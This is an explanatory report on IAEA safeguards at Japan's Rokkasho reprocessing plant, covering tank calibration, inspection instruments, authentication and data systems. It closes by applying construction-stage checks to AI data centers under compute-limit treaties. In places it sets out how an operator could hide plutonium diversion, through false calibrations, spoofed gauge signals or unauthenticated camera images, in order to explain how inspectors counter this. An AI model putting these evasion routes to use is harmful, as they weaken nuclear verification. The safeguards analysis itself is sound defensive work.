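The lowest tier offers little protection against a dishonest operator, but a false calibration would have to stay believable for as long as the plant runs. If tank A's equation gives 1,000 litres sent and tank B's gives 1,010 litres received, inspectors who monitor both tanks will notice the difference after enough transfers. To avoid this, the operator would also have to falsify the calibrations of neighbouring tanks, some of which could be in a higher tier.

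In the middle tier, the inspectors can compare their own record of one pass with the operator's records of the others. If the pass they watched gives a volume 0.3% larger than two passes they didn't watch, they can ask for another pass. But with only one reliable pass, they can't tell whether an odd result comes from the tank or from something that went wrong that day, such as a leaking hose or a sudden change in temperature.

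Three inspected passes largely solve that problem, and averaging them reduces the random error by a factor of about 1.7. But they can't correct an error in the measuring vessel. If a vessel labelled 1,000 litres really delivers 1,001, all three passes will agree, and the operator will underestimate every volume in that tank by 0.1%. In the tank where the plant measures its plutonium input, this error would make the accounts show 8 kg too little entering in a year of full production, and someone could remove that much without creating a loss on paper. The error would mostly cancel if the same vessel had also been used to calibrate the output tank, but inspectors can't count on that, so they need to check the vessel itself against an independent standard. Ehinger and Johnson don't say whether "full inspection" included this check. One safeguard ISO describes is to put a fixed-volume vessel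 on a scale, so that each addition has two separate measurements.

The tiers also saved inspectors a lot of time. Ehinger and Johnson don't give the number of tanks in each tier, but they list 12 vessels with high-accuracy pressure gauges and 80 with ordinary ones. The total of 92 fits "a little less than 100", so the top tier may have been roughly those 12. Watching three 12-hour passes on all 92 tanks would have taken about 3,300 hours. Watching three passes on only 12 tanks would have taken 432 hours, plus 12 hours for each single pass in the middle tier. Even with this reduction, Ehinger and Johnson call the work "cumbersome, slow, and resource intensive".

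The 12 most important vessels had a reported volume uncertainty of ±0.05% during commissioning. In the hypothetical tank, that would be 15 litres, containing less than 40 grams of plutonium. This is better than the Tokai result, but it comes from new equipment under test conditions, while Hosoma's figures include years of use with plutonium. It also covers only the volume. The operator still has to mix the solution, take a sample and measure the plutonium concentration, which adds errors.

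### Checking a calibration after the cells close

A tank's volume can change after calibration, for instance because its supports shift or workers alter a pipe inside it. A dip tube can also move or become partly blocked, so even a correct calibration gives wrong volumes. Inspectors therefore need to repeat at least part of the calibration from time to time. At Rokkasho, the way JNFL did the first calibrations made this difficult.

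In many cases, the crew set up the measuring vessels inside the open cell and fed the liquid directly into the tank. Once the cell is closed, later checks have to start from the aisles outside and use feed lines that the original calibration may not have included. The extra pipe introduces errors. For example, a line 25 mm wide and 30 metres long holds about 15 litres. If the line is dry at the start and some liquid stays in it, less reaches the tank than was measured out. If the new result differs from the old one by 10 litres, inspectors can't easily tell whether the tank has changed or the feed line caused the difference.

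Rechecking a tank's calibration is harder once the tank has held plutonium. At Tokai, staff then used dilute nitric acid instead of pure water, because plutonium residues can form polymers when the acidity is very low. The density of the acid was less certain than that of fresh water, because staff could not be sure they had cleaned the tank completely and inspectors could not easily confirm it. The starting volume is also harder to establish. ISO notes that if a tank can't be emptied completely, its level gauge can't directly measure the liquid left in it (the heel), except possibly in the very first pass, when the tank may still be dry.

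Rechecks are still worthwhile. Hosoma reports that the Tokai facility did one almost every year and accepted volume differences of up to 0.08%. The results stayed within that limit, although they showed a small trend over time. In a 30,000-litre tank, the same limit would allow a difference of 24 litres, containing 60 grams of plutonium. A recheck like this would easily detect a large structure added to the tank, but perhaps not a narrow pipe.

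Ehinger and Johnson recommend installing permanent calibration systems and using them from the first pass. The measuring vessel and feed lines would stay in place, with the controls where people can reach them after the cells close. Inspectors could then repeat a pass twenty years later with the same equipment and by the same route, so any difference in the results would be much more likely to come from a change in the tank. Their lessons from Tokai already included that calibration systems should last as long as the plant and be usable by both the operator and the inspectors.

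Such a system would take up space, and each feed line would need another penetration into the cell. Inspectors would have to trace each line and make sure nobody could use it to siphon solution out. The measuring vessel would also need a seal and regular checks, because a dent or deposit in it would affect every later calibration. For the few tanks that determine the plant's plutonium accounts, these drawbacks seem small compared with the difficulty of interpreting a recheck done through an unfamiliar pipe. For a minor tank, the operator's data and occasional comparisons with neighbouring tanks may be enough.

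### The fault in the input accountability tank

The input accountability tank is where the plant makes its first accurate measurement of dissolved fuel. Before building it, the Japanese side made an exact copy at a demonstration facility to learn how the tank would work and how well they could measure its contents. Hosoma also mentions a Japanese project called LASTAC, which tested a tank for large-scale reprocessing and supported the usual assumption about how such tanks expand when heated. The project may have used the same copy, but Hosoma doesn't say so.

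The real tank had sheaths around its dip tubes to keep them steady while the operator mixed the solution. The operator must mix the solution because a sample from a poorly mixed tank may not have the same plutonium concentration as the rest. If a tube bent or shifted, it would no longer measure pressure at the same height as during calibration.

JNFL found the fault during cold commissioning, when it tested the plant's systems without spent fuel. According to Ehinger and Johnson, air bubbling out of the dip tubes collected under the sheaths and made the pressure readings wrong. They don't give the size or direction of the error, but a simple model shows how it could arise. Suppose a sheath is closed at the top and extends 10 mm below the tip of the tube. Trapped air gradually fills the sheath and pushes the liquid down to the sheath's lower edge, so the gauge measures the pressure there instead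 of at the tip. In a solution of 1,400 kg per cubic metre, the reading is about 137 pascals too high. In the invented tank, that error would overstate the volume by 100 litres and the plutonium by 250 grams.

Calibration would correct most of this error if the pocket of air always stayed the same size. But if the pocket grows, shrinks or escapes during mixing, the same amount of solution could give different readings at different times, and no single equation could convert them all to the right volume.

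The IAEA asked for a correction, and JNFL had to cut the sheaths away, "at great cost and time". Workers could still reach the tank's interior because it had not yet contained spent fuel.

Neither account explains why the tests on the copy failed to reveal the problem. The copy may have lacked the sheaths, if designers added them later to steady the tubes, although that would be hard to reconcile with its description as "exact". It may have had them but been tested with a different airflow, with less mixing, or too briefly for air to collect. The testers may also have checked only whether the readings were repeatable, without comparing them closely enough with the amount of liquid they had put in. The reason matters to anyone planning a similar test, because each possibility suggests a different precaution.

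Johnson and Ehinger still strongly recommend building such copies, and want the IAEA and the national authorities to actively help verify the test results. This is sensible, because an inspector could ask for tests with known amounts of liquid, the planned airflow and repeated mixing, and check the readings against the known volume each time. But even a perfect test on a copy can't replace calibrating the real tank, because two tanks built from the same drawing can differ by a few millimetres.

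Comparing the tank with its drawings would not have revealed the fault either, because the sheaths were part of the as-built design and their position and length matched it. To find out whether a design gives correct measurements, someone has to fill the tank and run it as the operator intends to, and do this while people can still get inside to change it.

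## Fitting inspectors' instruments into the plant

The pressure gauges on Rokkasho's tanks use dip tubes that JNFL needed anyway to run the plant. Many of the inspectors' other instruments needed additions to the building, such as a hole through a shielding wall or a cable route that nobody could tamper with unnoticed. Designers can provide these cheaply if they hear about them early enough. The IAEA calls it "safeguards by design" when engineers take inspectors' needs into account while still designing a facility. Rokkasho's builders did this for some instruments, but others needed expensive changes later.

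### What an instrument needs from a building

In the imaginary three-tank cell, tank A drains through a valve that the operator normally keeps closed. Suppose inspectors want to watch this valve with a camera and a radiation detector. The camera needs light and a clear view, and the detector needs to be close because radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance. At 3 metres, the detector would receive only 1/36 of the radiation it would receive at 50 cm.

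The best place for the detector is in an opening through the cell wall, where workers can pull it out from the safe side. If it were outside the cell, a metre of concrete would block nearly all the radiation. If it were inside, the radiation would gradually damage the electronics, and nobody could go in to repair them. The detector has to come with enough shielding to plug the opening, or radiation would escape through it.

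The table compares the work of providing for such an instrument before and after construction.

| Need | On the drawing | In the finished plant |
|---|---|---|
| A place with a clear view | Shift a pipe or bracket on the plan | Move real equipment or accept a blocked view |
| An opening | Cast a steel sleeve into the wall | Drill through reinforced concrete |
| Shielding | Shape the sleeve and the plug to fit together | Stack heavy blocks wherever the floor can carry them |
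| Power | Add a circuit | Find spare capacity and run a new cable |
| A protected cable route | Reserve a conduit | Thread a cable through full ducts and fire barriers |
| Access for repair | Put the electronics in a room people can enter | Stop work nearby, or send people into a hazardous area |
| A data line | Lay a fiber with the plant's own | Repeat the power cable's route, with the same problems |

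Drilling the opening is probably the hardest of these jobs. The drill may cut steel bars that help the building withstand an earthquake, so engineers have to recalculate the wall's strength and the regulator may have to approve the change. If the cell is already contaminated, drilling also opens a path for radioactive dust. Inspectors then have to verify the new hole like any other penetration.

*International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants*, a 2019 IAEA guide, also recommends giving instruments their own electrical circuits, so that the operator can cut power to a machine for maintenance without switching off the detector beside it. The instruments need backup power, and clear labels on their cables and circuit breakers.

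Access for repair matters because even reliable equipment fails. The guide gives 150 months between failures as an example of good reliability for monitoring equipment. At that rate, a plant with 120 such systems, roughly the number at Rokkasho, would have nearly ten failures a year.

### The installed systems

Ehinger and Johnson count more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems at Rokkasho and about 70 camera systems, which together produce hundreds of signals. The table shows some of the main ones. A glove box is a sealed enclosure with built-in gloves that let workers handle the material inside.

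| Part of the plant | Instruments | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel ponds | 12 cameras above the water and 6 below, 8 neutron and 8 gamma detectors | Confirming that spent fuel has arrived and watching the stock |
| Fuel feeding and shearing | 4 combined camera and radiation detectors | Following the fuel to the shears |
| Cladding waste | 3 combined camera and radiation detectors, 6 neutron counters | Following the drums and estimating the plutonium in them |
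| Process tanks | Separate gauges on 12 tanks, shared signals from 80 | Tracking solution from tank to tank |
| Powder conversion | 142 neutron detectors on glove boxes | Estimating how much plutonium is in each box |
| Powder storage | Cameras, neutron detectors and a seal | Showing that stored cans stay where they are |

Rokkasho has so many inspection instruments partly because it is far from IAEA headquarters in Vienna. Ehinger and Johnson say that a plant near headquarters could rely more on visiting inspectors and less on expensive equipment that runs unattended. The other reason is that plutonium accounting is weak at this scale. Johnson and Ehinger call the continuous monitoring of material from one end of the plant to the other the "center piece" of the safeguards approach.

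They also think there are too many cameras. If 70 cameras each took a picture every five minutes, they would produce 20,160 pictures a day, and an inspector who spent one second on each would need more than five and a half hours. Software can pick out the pictures in which something moves, but Ehinger and Johnson say reviewing those still takes a lot of time. In some difficult places, the IAEA used cameras where a more sophisticated automatic sensor might have worked.

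### Detectors in the cell walls

The seven combined detectors, for example, depend on the building. Each of the four on the fuel lines goes through the wall of a cell and contains a digital camera, a neutron detector and an ionization chamber, which measures gamma radiation. The three on the waste lines work on the same principle. The 2019 guide describes a unit of this type as a cylinder that fits into a shielding wall. Its camera can have a normal or a wide-angle lens, and an internal shield protects the sensitive electronics. Technicians can service the unit without entering the cell.

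Inspectors have to follow the fuel closely here because this is the last stage at which they can count it. A fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel tubes) from a pressurized-water reactor typically contains about 0.45 tonnes of uranium. About 1% of that, or 4.5 kg, has become plutonium, so two assemblies contain more than a significant quantity. At full capacity, Rokkasho would shear almost 1,800 such assemblies a year. After shearing, inspectors have no accurate measurement until the dissolved fuel reaches the input accountability tank.

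An assembly enters the feeding cell from the storage pond. A tilting crane moves it to the shearing cell, where a shearing machine cuts it up. The four wall units record it along the way, and on each line a radiation-resistant camera inside the cell monitors the shears. If the units' clocks agree, the order of the signals also shows which way the fuel is moving.

Using a camera and radiation detectors together makes deception harder, because a dummy assembly could look real on camera but would not emit the expected radiation, while a strong radiation source in a box could trigger a detector but would not look like an assembly. Neutrons are especially informative because spent fuel emits them steadily, while irradiated metal parts without fuel emit only gamma rays. The table shows how an inspector might interpret different combinations of camera images and detector readings.

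| Camera shows | Neutrons | Gamma rays | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assembly | Yes | Yes | Spent fuel, as declared |
| An assembly | No | Yes | Metal parts without fuel, or a failed neutron detector |
| An assembly | No | No | A dummy, or something shielding the detectors |
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | A blocked camera, or fuel moving out of view |

The system has weak points. A signal that shows fuel is present may not show that a tenth of its rods are missing. JNFL owns the only cameras that can read an assembly's serial number before shearing, and Ehinger and Johnson list them as unauthenticated. With a false image, the operator could pass one assembly off as another that contained less plutonium. The wall units would still show that spent fuel had reached the shears, so the deception would be about the amount of plutonium, which would be measured in the input tank soon afterwards.

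The three units on the waste side follow drums of hulls, the leftover pieces of fuel tubing. Someone could deliberately leave fuel undissolved and take it out of the plant in one of these drums, so neutron counters measure each one. The wall units record the drum's number and track it from the filling station to the counters and on to storage, which makes it hard to measure one drum and store another.

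The neutron counters measure plutonium indirectly. They detect neutrons from curium, another element in spent fuel, and inspectors calculate the amount of plutonium from the ratio of the two elements in the dissolved fuel. Suppose the dissolved fuel contains 200 grams of plutonium for every gram of curium. If a drum's neutrons indicate 0.2 grams of curium, inspectors would calculate that it holds about 40 grams of plutonium. But if the ratio in the drum's undissolved scraps is 250 to 1, it holds 50 grams. Specialists at Tokai were still debating in 2009 whether the two ratios are the same, and Ehinger and Johnson call Rokkasho's hull measurements only "semi-quantitative".

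Neither of their reports says how well the wall units performed during the spent-fuel tests, when the openings went into the design, or what they cost.

### Requirements that are too early or too late

For some other equipment, the IAEA would have needed JNFL to change its design, and JNFL's contracts made that very difficult. Ehinger and Johnson don't describe the contract terms, but a contractor that has agreed to build a fixed design at a fixed price will want more money and time for changes. Moving a sleeve by half a metre, for example, can mean new reinforcement drawings, new shielding calculations and new positions for nearby pipes.

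The IAEA had also not yet settled its approach, so JNFL could fairly have asked what exactly the agency wanted. Ehinger and Johnson consider this partly unavoidable, because an inspectorate needs to understand a plant before it can identify the weak points, and the designers may have finished by then.

Specifying everything early also has risks. If inspectors ask for an opening opposite the drain valve and the designers move the valve behind tank B a year later, the tank will block the inspectors' view of the valve, and JNFL will already have paid for the opening. Electronics also change quickly, so a cabinet that fits the chosen equipment may not fit its replacement fifteen years later.

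Spare capacity is a partial solution. If, for example, a capped sleeve costs 1 unit during construction and a hole drilled afterwards costs 40, the sleeve is worth providing when the chance of needing it is above 2.5%. If the sleeve has only an even chance of being in a useful position, the threshold rises to 5%, which is still low. But each spare sleeve is also a penetration that inspectors have to seal and recheck, and the IAEA asks designers in its guide to keep the number of penetrations low. Spare sleeves therefore make most sense in the rooms with the most important diversion routes.

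The guide suggests dividing the requirements by how early inspectors can specify them. Early on, inspectors can say which activities they want to watch, even if they don't yet know where each camera will go. Designers can then bring power, data lines and spare cable space into the room, and the parties can decide the exact positions later. The guide also recommends keeping a written list of the requirements and reviewing it whenever the plant's design or the inspection plan changes.

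This approach works less well for authentication and data formats, where spare space in the building doesn't help. The IAEA dealt with both too late at Rokkasho.

### Authenticating shared instruments

LASCAR, the forum that advised on the plant, had recommended that the IAEA, the Japanese authorities and in some cases JNFL share instruments. Sharing saves money and space, but the IAEA must then draw its own conclusions from equipment that the party under inspection may own or maintain. It therefore needs authentication, which means measures showing that data come from the stated instrument and that nobody has altered them.

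Inspectors share JNFL's level gauges on 80 of Rokkasho's tanks. Each gauge converts the pressure in the tank's dip tubes into an electrical signal. A splitter sends one copy of the signal to JNFL and another to an inspectors' cabinet in the same building, which forwards it to the inspectors' computer. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, a 2019 conference paper that JNFL co-wrote, presents signal splitting as the company's established way of giving inspectors the information they need.

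Someone could falsify a reading at several points. A digital signature could reveal changes made after the data left the cabinet. The cabinet would use a secret key to calculate a code from each reading and its time, and send the code with the data. If someone then changed 1,000 litres to 990, the code would no longer match. But a signature would not reveal a false signal fed into the cable before the cabinet, because the cabinet would sign that too. It also would not reveal that someone had disconnected the gauge from the dip tube and attached it to a pump that imitates the right pressure.

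Inspectors therefore also need physical protection for their instruments, such as sealed boxes that show if they have been opened and special conduit around the cables. They can test an optical cable by sending a pulse of light down it and timing the reflections. A splice 120 metres away would return an echo after about 1.2 millionths of a second, and any echo that wasn't there the year before would need an explanation. Comparing neighbouring tanks can also expose false readings, as it can false calibrations.

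Most of Rokkasho's shared systems had few or no such protections in their original design. Adding them later raised the total cost significantly, though Johnson and Ehinger give no figure. They think that earlier talks with the developers and proper tests by outside experts could have avoided much of the work. The IAEA had also planned to share JNFL's system for measuring drums of low-level waste from powder conversion, but couldn't justify the cost of authenticating it. Inspectors instead remeasure randomly chosen drums with their own detector on a trolley, which takes about 15 minutes per drum.

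The sampling system was a more successful adaptation. JNFL takes samples at 23 benches in six buildings, and each bench can draw from up to 24 vessels. The vials travel through air tubes at 20 metres a second. The IAEA and the Japanese authorities added their own machine for loading empty vials and their own sensors along the tubes to time each vial's journey. A vial should travel 300 metres in about 15 seconds, so if one took 40 seconds, inspectors would want to know where it had stopped.

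Physical protection can also fail by accident. Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (2021), a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, lists a damaged inspection seal at Rokkasho in an entry dated 5 August. The seal was near the ceiling of a basement room, on a box for cables that carry data from the glove boxes' neutron detectors. JNFL concluded from the marks that workers had hit it while taking down scaffolding put up for flood-protection work. The IAEA and the Japanese regulator replaced the seal on 19 August.

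JNFL's explanation is plausible, but inspectors couldn't tell from the damaged seal whether anyone had touched the cables in those two weeks. They would have to test the cables and look for unexplained changes in the data. A cable box out of the way of scaffolding would have been better, though it was hard to foresee in the 1990s where workers would need scaffolding decades later.

### The danger of seeing each other's data

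Even if a shared instrument is authenticated, an operator who sees the inspectors' measurements before declaring its own can adjust the declaration to match. Suppose glove boxes should contain 52 kg of plutonium, but someone has removed 2 kg. By chance, the inspectors' instrument reads 2 kg too high and shows 52 kg. An operator who has seen this reading knows that a declaration of 52 kg will match it. The IAEA therefore normally withholds its data from the operator and the state until it has received the operator's declaration.

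This rule is hard to apply to the glove-box system, because JNFL uses the system to help prepare its declarations and inspectors use it to check them. If a detector is miscalibrated, the two sides will agree on a wrong number. The check still has some value, because specialists calibrated the system during the spent-fuel tests by putting known amounts of plutonium into the boxes, and JNFL also uses its ordinary accounts. But it is weaker than a comparison between two separate instruments.

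Sharing with the government carries a similar risk, because Japan's national authorities are the IAEA's partner but also part of the state under inspection. Johnson and Ehinger say the IAEA needs assurance that the state can't use what it knows about the instruments to help the operator defeat them.

### The inspectors' data system

The instruments are of little use unless inspectors can compare their readings with each other and with JNFL's declarations. If the 80 tanks with shared gauges each sent one reading a minute, they would produce 115,200 readings a day. The IAEA therefore developed a central system for Rokkasho that collects instrument data, laboratory results and JNFL's declarations.

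For the tanks, the software looks for events such as filling or emptying and compares them with the pattern of a normal operation. It also calculates the volume that left one tank and the volume that reached the next, and alerts an inspector if they differ too much. The inspector can then go back to the original readings.

The IAEA started on this system "much too late", according to Ehinger and Johnson. By then JNFL had its own way of formatting and sending declarations, and it had to change both at considerable cost. In a hypothetical case, if JNFL listed each transfer by batch number and finishing time, but the inspectors' software identified it by tank and starting time, the software couldn't match the two records without more information. JNFL might then have to change every program that produces the declaration. Johnson and Ehinger say that the IAEA, the state and the operator all found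 it "a costly and frustrating experience, with less than optimal results".

They recommend specifying the three parties' data systems together with the plant, so that the systems can exchange information but remain independent. They also advise against any physical connection between the inspectors' system and the plant's control system, because a fault or an intruder could cross between them. JNFL would have good reason to refuse one anyway.

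### Who should own the instruments, and who should pay

The IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL shared the cost of the project, and other governments contributed development work, equipment and staff. Johnson and Ehinger say the IAEA can't afford the accounting and inspection systems at a large commercial plant, and they think the operator should pay the largest share. They don't give the project's total cost or say how the parties divided it.

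Sharing instruments avoids the extra money, space and maintenance that a second set of gauges on 80 tanks would need, and sometimes there is room for only one instrument. The IAEA and the Japanese authorities also share the inspectors' laboratory on the site, which they run together. It gives them quick results without shipping radioactive samples to Austria. But if a shared facility stops working, all its users can lose the service at once. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* describes efforts to use JNFL's own laboratory as a substitute. JNFL had not designed that laboratory for inspections, so one difficulty was authenticating the samples and procedures.

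The argument for separate instruments is that authenticating shared ones can cost more than sharing saves. Ehinger and Johnson concluded in December 2009 that it might have been cheaper and more practical for the IAEA to own and control the equipment. They "highly recommended" separate systems for the operator, the state and the IAEA wherever possible, but the same report also advised considering joint use to share costs. Eight months later, they wrote only that separate systems "may be a better choice when possible".

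JNFL's more favorable view of signal splitting doesn't necessarily contradict theirs, because splitting a signal spares the operator a second set of gauges in a crowded plant but leaves the IAEA to make sure it can trust the result. For this reason, the 2019 guide advises the parties to consider everyone's costs over the plant's whole life.

The way Rokkasho's tanks are measured seems a sensible compromise. The 12 most important tanks have separate high-accuracy gauges, which the IAEA shares with the Japanese authorities but not with JNFL, while the other 80 rely on split signals. Inspectors can use the separate gauges to check neighbouring tanks, and according to the guide, some sensors may not need their own authentication if inspectors can compare them with trusted ones. This works only if inspectors know how the tanks connect, so they need to have traced the pipes first.

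Ehinger and Johnson also recommended that later plants use instruments with replaceable modules kept on site, so that inspectors could make repairs without waiting for a technician from Vienna. They wanted the instruments to have enough self-diagnosis for headquarters to guide the inspectors. They also considered well-trained inspectors in the plant more valuable than any of the equipment.

### Safeguards by design after Rokkasho

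The IAEA has since turned much of this advice into a series of guides. In the volume on reprocessing plants, it advises buyers to specify authentication before purchasing shared equipment, because equipment without it can be unusable for inspections. It also recommends deciding early which data will leave the site and setting aside a room that normally only inspectors can enter. A state has to declare its design early, but the guide has no legal force to make it add a sleeve or a cable, and the IAEA describes safeguards by design as voluntary.

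J-MOX, a factory that JNFL is building on the same site, is the most direct test of whether the lessons help. It will turn Rokkasho's mixed oxide powder into reactor fuel. Chew, Emmer and colleagues describe plans for more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras in *J-MOX Project*. The IAEA set up its J-MOX project in 2005, five years before construction began. A joint committee of the IAEA, the Japanese authorities and JNFL has met since 2006. It must approve the requirements, concepts and test results for shared equipment before developers start the next stage.

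The parties also standardized parts of the equipment and software so that systems from different suppliers would work together. More recently, JNFL has given IAEA staff virtual tours of a 3D model of the plant. JNFL and the IAEA can now agree on where an instrument will go before the room is built, a discussion that came too late for parts of Rokkasho.

Despite this early planning, J-MOX has been delayed. Construction stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and work on the main building resumed only in September 2022. The IAEA had drafted its inspection approach in 2006 and was revising it around 2024 to fit its newer objectives for Japan. It had originally budgeted for the plant to start in 2012. Chew and colleagues warn that equipment may age in storage and software may become outdated before the plant opens. The cameras are less of a concern because the IAEA can use them elsewhere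 and buy new ones later, which it can't do with instruments made for one particular glove box.

Chew and colleagues say that standardization and close cooperation reduce costs, but they give no measured saving. They work for the IAEA, the Japanese authorities and JNFL, which all have an interest in presenting the project as a success. The plant also has no operating record, since JNFL's January 2026 plan schedules its first fuel for fiscal 2030 (International Panel on Fissile Materials). The summary of IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes* (2025) also says that early planning helps reduce costs and avoid retrofits, but it gives no figure.

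The claim is plausible, because Rokkasho's late changes were expensive. Measuring the saving at J-MOX would require recording how many instruments needed changes after installation, what those changes cost and how many days inspectors spent on site, and comparing the figures with Rokkasho's. The comparison would still be imperfect, because J-MOX's instruments should be easier to install. The plant handles powder and solid fuel in glove boxes and has no tanks of highly radioactive solution.

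## Checking a data center's floor plan and power supply during construction

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of specialized chips that train and run AI models. If governments agreed to limit the computing used to train a model, their inspectors would want to know how many chips each building can hold, power and cool, and whether it has any undeclared rooms, power cables or cooling pipes. As at Rokkasho, some of this is much easier to check before the builders finish.

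### Agreements and proposals

No international agreement known to be in force in late November 2026 requires such checks. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel was not yet working in mid-November (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)). The accord in that headline is about protecting supply chains, and VOA's account of it mentions no inspections. President Trump has since said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). A bill before the US Congress would require location tracking on exported chips (Mondaq's *Navigating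 GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*), but it does not cover the buildings that house them.

Researchers have gone further than governments. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explicitly propose borrowing the IAEA's design information verification. Inspectors would visit data centers during construction to check that they had no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. The proposal is one short paragraph in a list of 15 supplementary measures, which they consider too narrow or too easy to evade to rely on alone.

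Other proposals mostly apply to data centers that are already built. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) propose that inspectors compare chips' serial numbers with a declared inventory and examine records of large training runs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) also propose comparing a data center's power use with the amount expected from its declared chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals, including these two, into 34 categories, none of which is inspection during construction.

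The most detailed draft treaty is in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Article V would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would update a register of the chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. The article does not require governments to provide plans of the buildings.

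The declaration and construction checks described next therefore apply the steps used at Rokkasho to ordinary data-center construction, and are not taken from any of these proposals. Nobody appears to have tried this approach.

### A declaration for a data center

A data center has no nuclear material to track, so its version of the IAEA's questionnaire would focus on whatever limits the number of chips.

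| Subject | What the owner declares | What inspectors compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Boundary, buildings, planned phases, expected users | Land records, permits, satellite images |
| Space | Size and purpose of every room, shaft and basement | Measurements inside and outside |
| Power | Every grid connection, power plant, transformer, generator and battery, with a wiring diagram down to each hall | Rating plates, utility records, traced cables |
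| Cooling | Type, number and capacity of the units, and all pipe routes | Rating plates, pipe widths, flow tests |
| Chips | Type and maximum number in each hall, and the power they need | Delivery records, counts, the chip register |
| Other computing | Any equipment that is not for AI, and where it is | Visits, separate electricity meters |
| Reserves | Spare ducts, empty rooms, unused circuits, planned upgrades | Seals, later visits |

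Network links and built-in sensors would need their own entries. Owners already give local authorities some of this information. In the United States, permit applications can include blueprints, the number of buildings and the capacity of each backup generator, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute estimates the size of AI data centers. Inspectors could compare these applications with the owner's declaration and ask about any discrepancy, such as a room that was shown to the fire department but not declared.

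The deadline for declaring a project matters even more for a data center than for a reprocessing plant, because data centers are built faster. The sites Epoch tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation (GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026)). A rule like the IAEA's old one would let the owner wait until 180 days before the first chips arrived. In a one-year project, the first half of the work would be over by then, including the foundations. The declaration should be due when the owner decides to build, and certainly before digging starts.

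### How much undeclared power would matter

Inspectors can't trace every cable in a large data center, so they need to know how large an omission must be to be serious. Epoch, Scher and colleagues, and Koopmanschap and Barten all express computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would match it. Each H100 is rated at 700 watts, but the rest of the server and other computing equipment also need power. For a newer Nvidia system, the GB200 NVL72, Epoch puts the total at about 1.74 times the power of the chips alone, so applying that ratio to the H100 is only an approximation. Epoch's usual allowance for cooling and other building loads multiplies the result by another 1.2 to 1.4, giving 1.46 to 1.71 kilowatts per H100, or roughly 1.5.

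A hidden supply of 5 megawatts (MW) could therefore run about 3,300 H100s. At the 8-bit precision that Epoch believes most large training runs use, each chip can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips achieved 40% of that for 90 days, the total would be

3,333 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

In three months, the hidden chips could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations with 8-bit numbers, or half that with 16-bit numbers, which the chip handles half as fast. The 8-bit total is four times the roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues estimate it took to train gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released in 2025. But Epoch projected in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, 750 times the number hidden.

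Whether 5 MW of hidden power matters depends on the limit set on training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with an absolute limit on the operations in one training run: one at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table shows how much hidden power it would take to reach each limit in 90 days, under the same assumptions.

| Ceiling (operations) | H100s needed | Hidden power |
|---|---|---|
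| 10²⁴ | about 160 | 0.24 MW |
| 10²⁵ | about 1,600 | 2.4 MW |
| 10²⁷ | about 160,000 | 240 MW |

Under the lowest ceiling, inspectors would look for a power supply no bigger than a supermarket might need, and under the highest, for more power than a large data-center building uses. A treaty with a ceiling of 10²⁵ might have inspectors trace every circuit that can carry more than half a megawatt and a random sample of the rest, because several small circuits can together carry as much power as a large one.

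These figures would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If a treaty lowered its ceiling to keep pace, the figure of 2.4 MW for hidden power would fall to 0.8 MW after one year and 0.27 MW after two. Newer chips also do more computing per watt.

Electricity meters alone can't rule out undeclared chips, for much the same reason that accounting alone couldn't rule out diverted plutonium at Rokkasho. A meter error of 0.5% at a site that draws 1,000 MW is 5 MW, enough to power all 3,300 chips in the example. As with plutonium, inspectors can compensate by finding the possible routes, which in a data center are the cables and pipes.

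### From foundations to load tests

At Rokkasho, radiation ended inspectors' access. People can work in a data center's halls for as long as it runs, but parts of the building still become hard to inspect. Concrete covers the ducts, operators don't open live switchboards just for an inspection, and once the chips arrive the owner will want to keep outsiders away from them. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that every extra measure of assurance in an AI agreement may expose valuable information. An empty building has much less to expose, which is a strong reason to inspect it early.

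In a hypothetical case, a builder declares that a building will have 50 MW of computing equipment and a total demand of 60 MW, enough for about 40,000 H100s, but secretly plans to power another 3,300.

While the foundations are being built, inspectors would measure the depth of the excavation to rule out an undeclared basement, as they did at Rokkasho. They would also count the cable ducts and find both ends of each before contractors cover them with concrete and soil. A hidden 5 MW supply at 20,000 volts would draw only about 144 amperes, which one cable less than 10 cm thick can carry. If the drawings show 24 ducts, six of them spare, that cable could run through any of the spares. Some ducts may lead off the site, and inspectors would want to see where they come out, because the extra chips could be in a neighboring warehouse.

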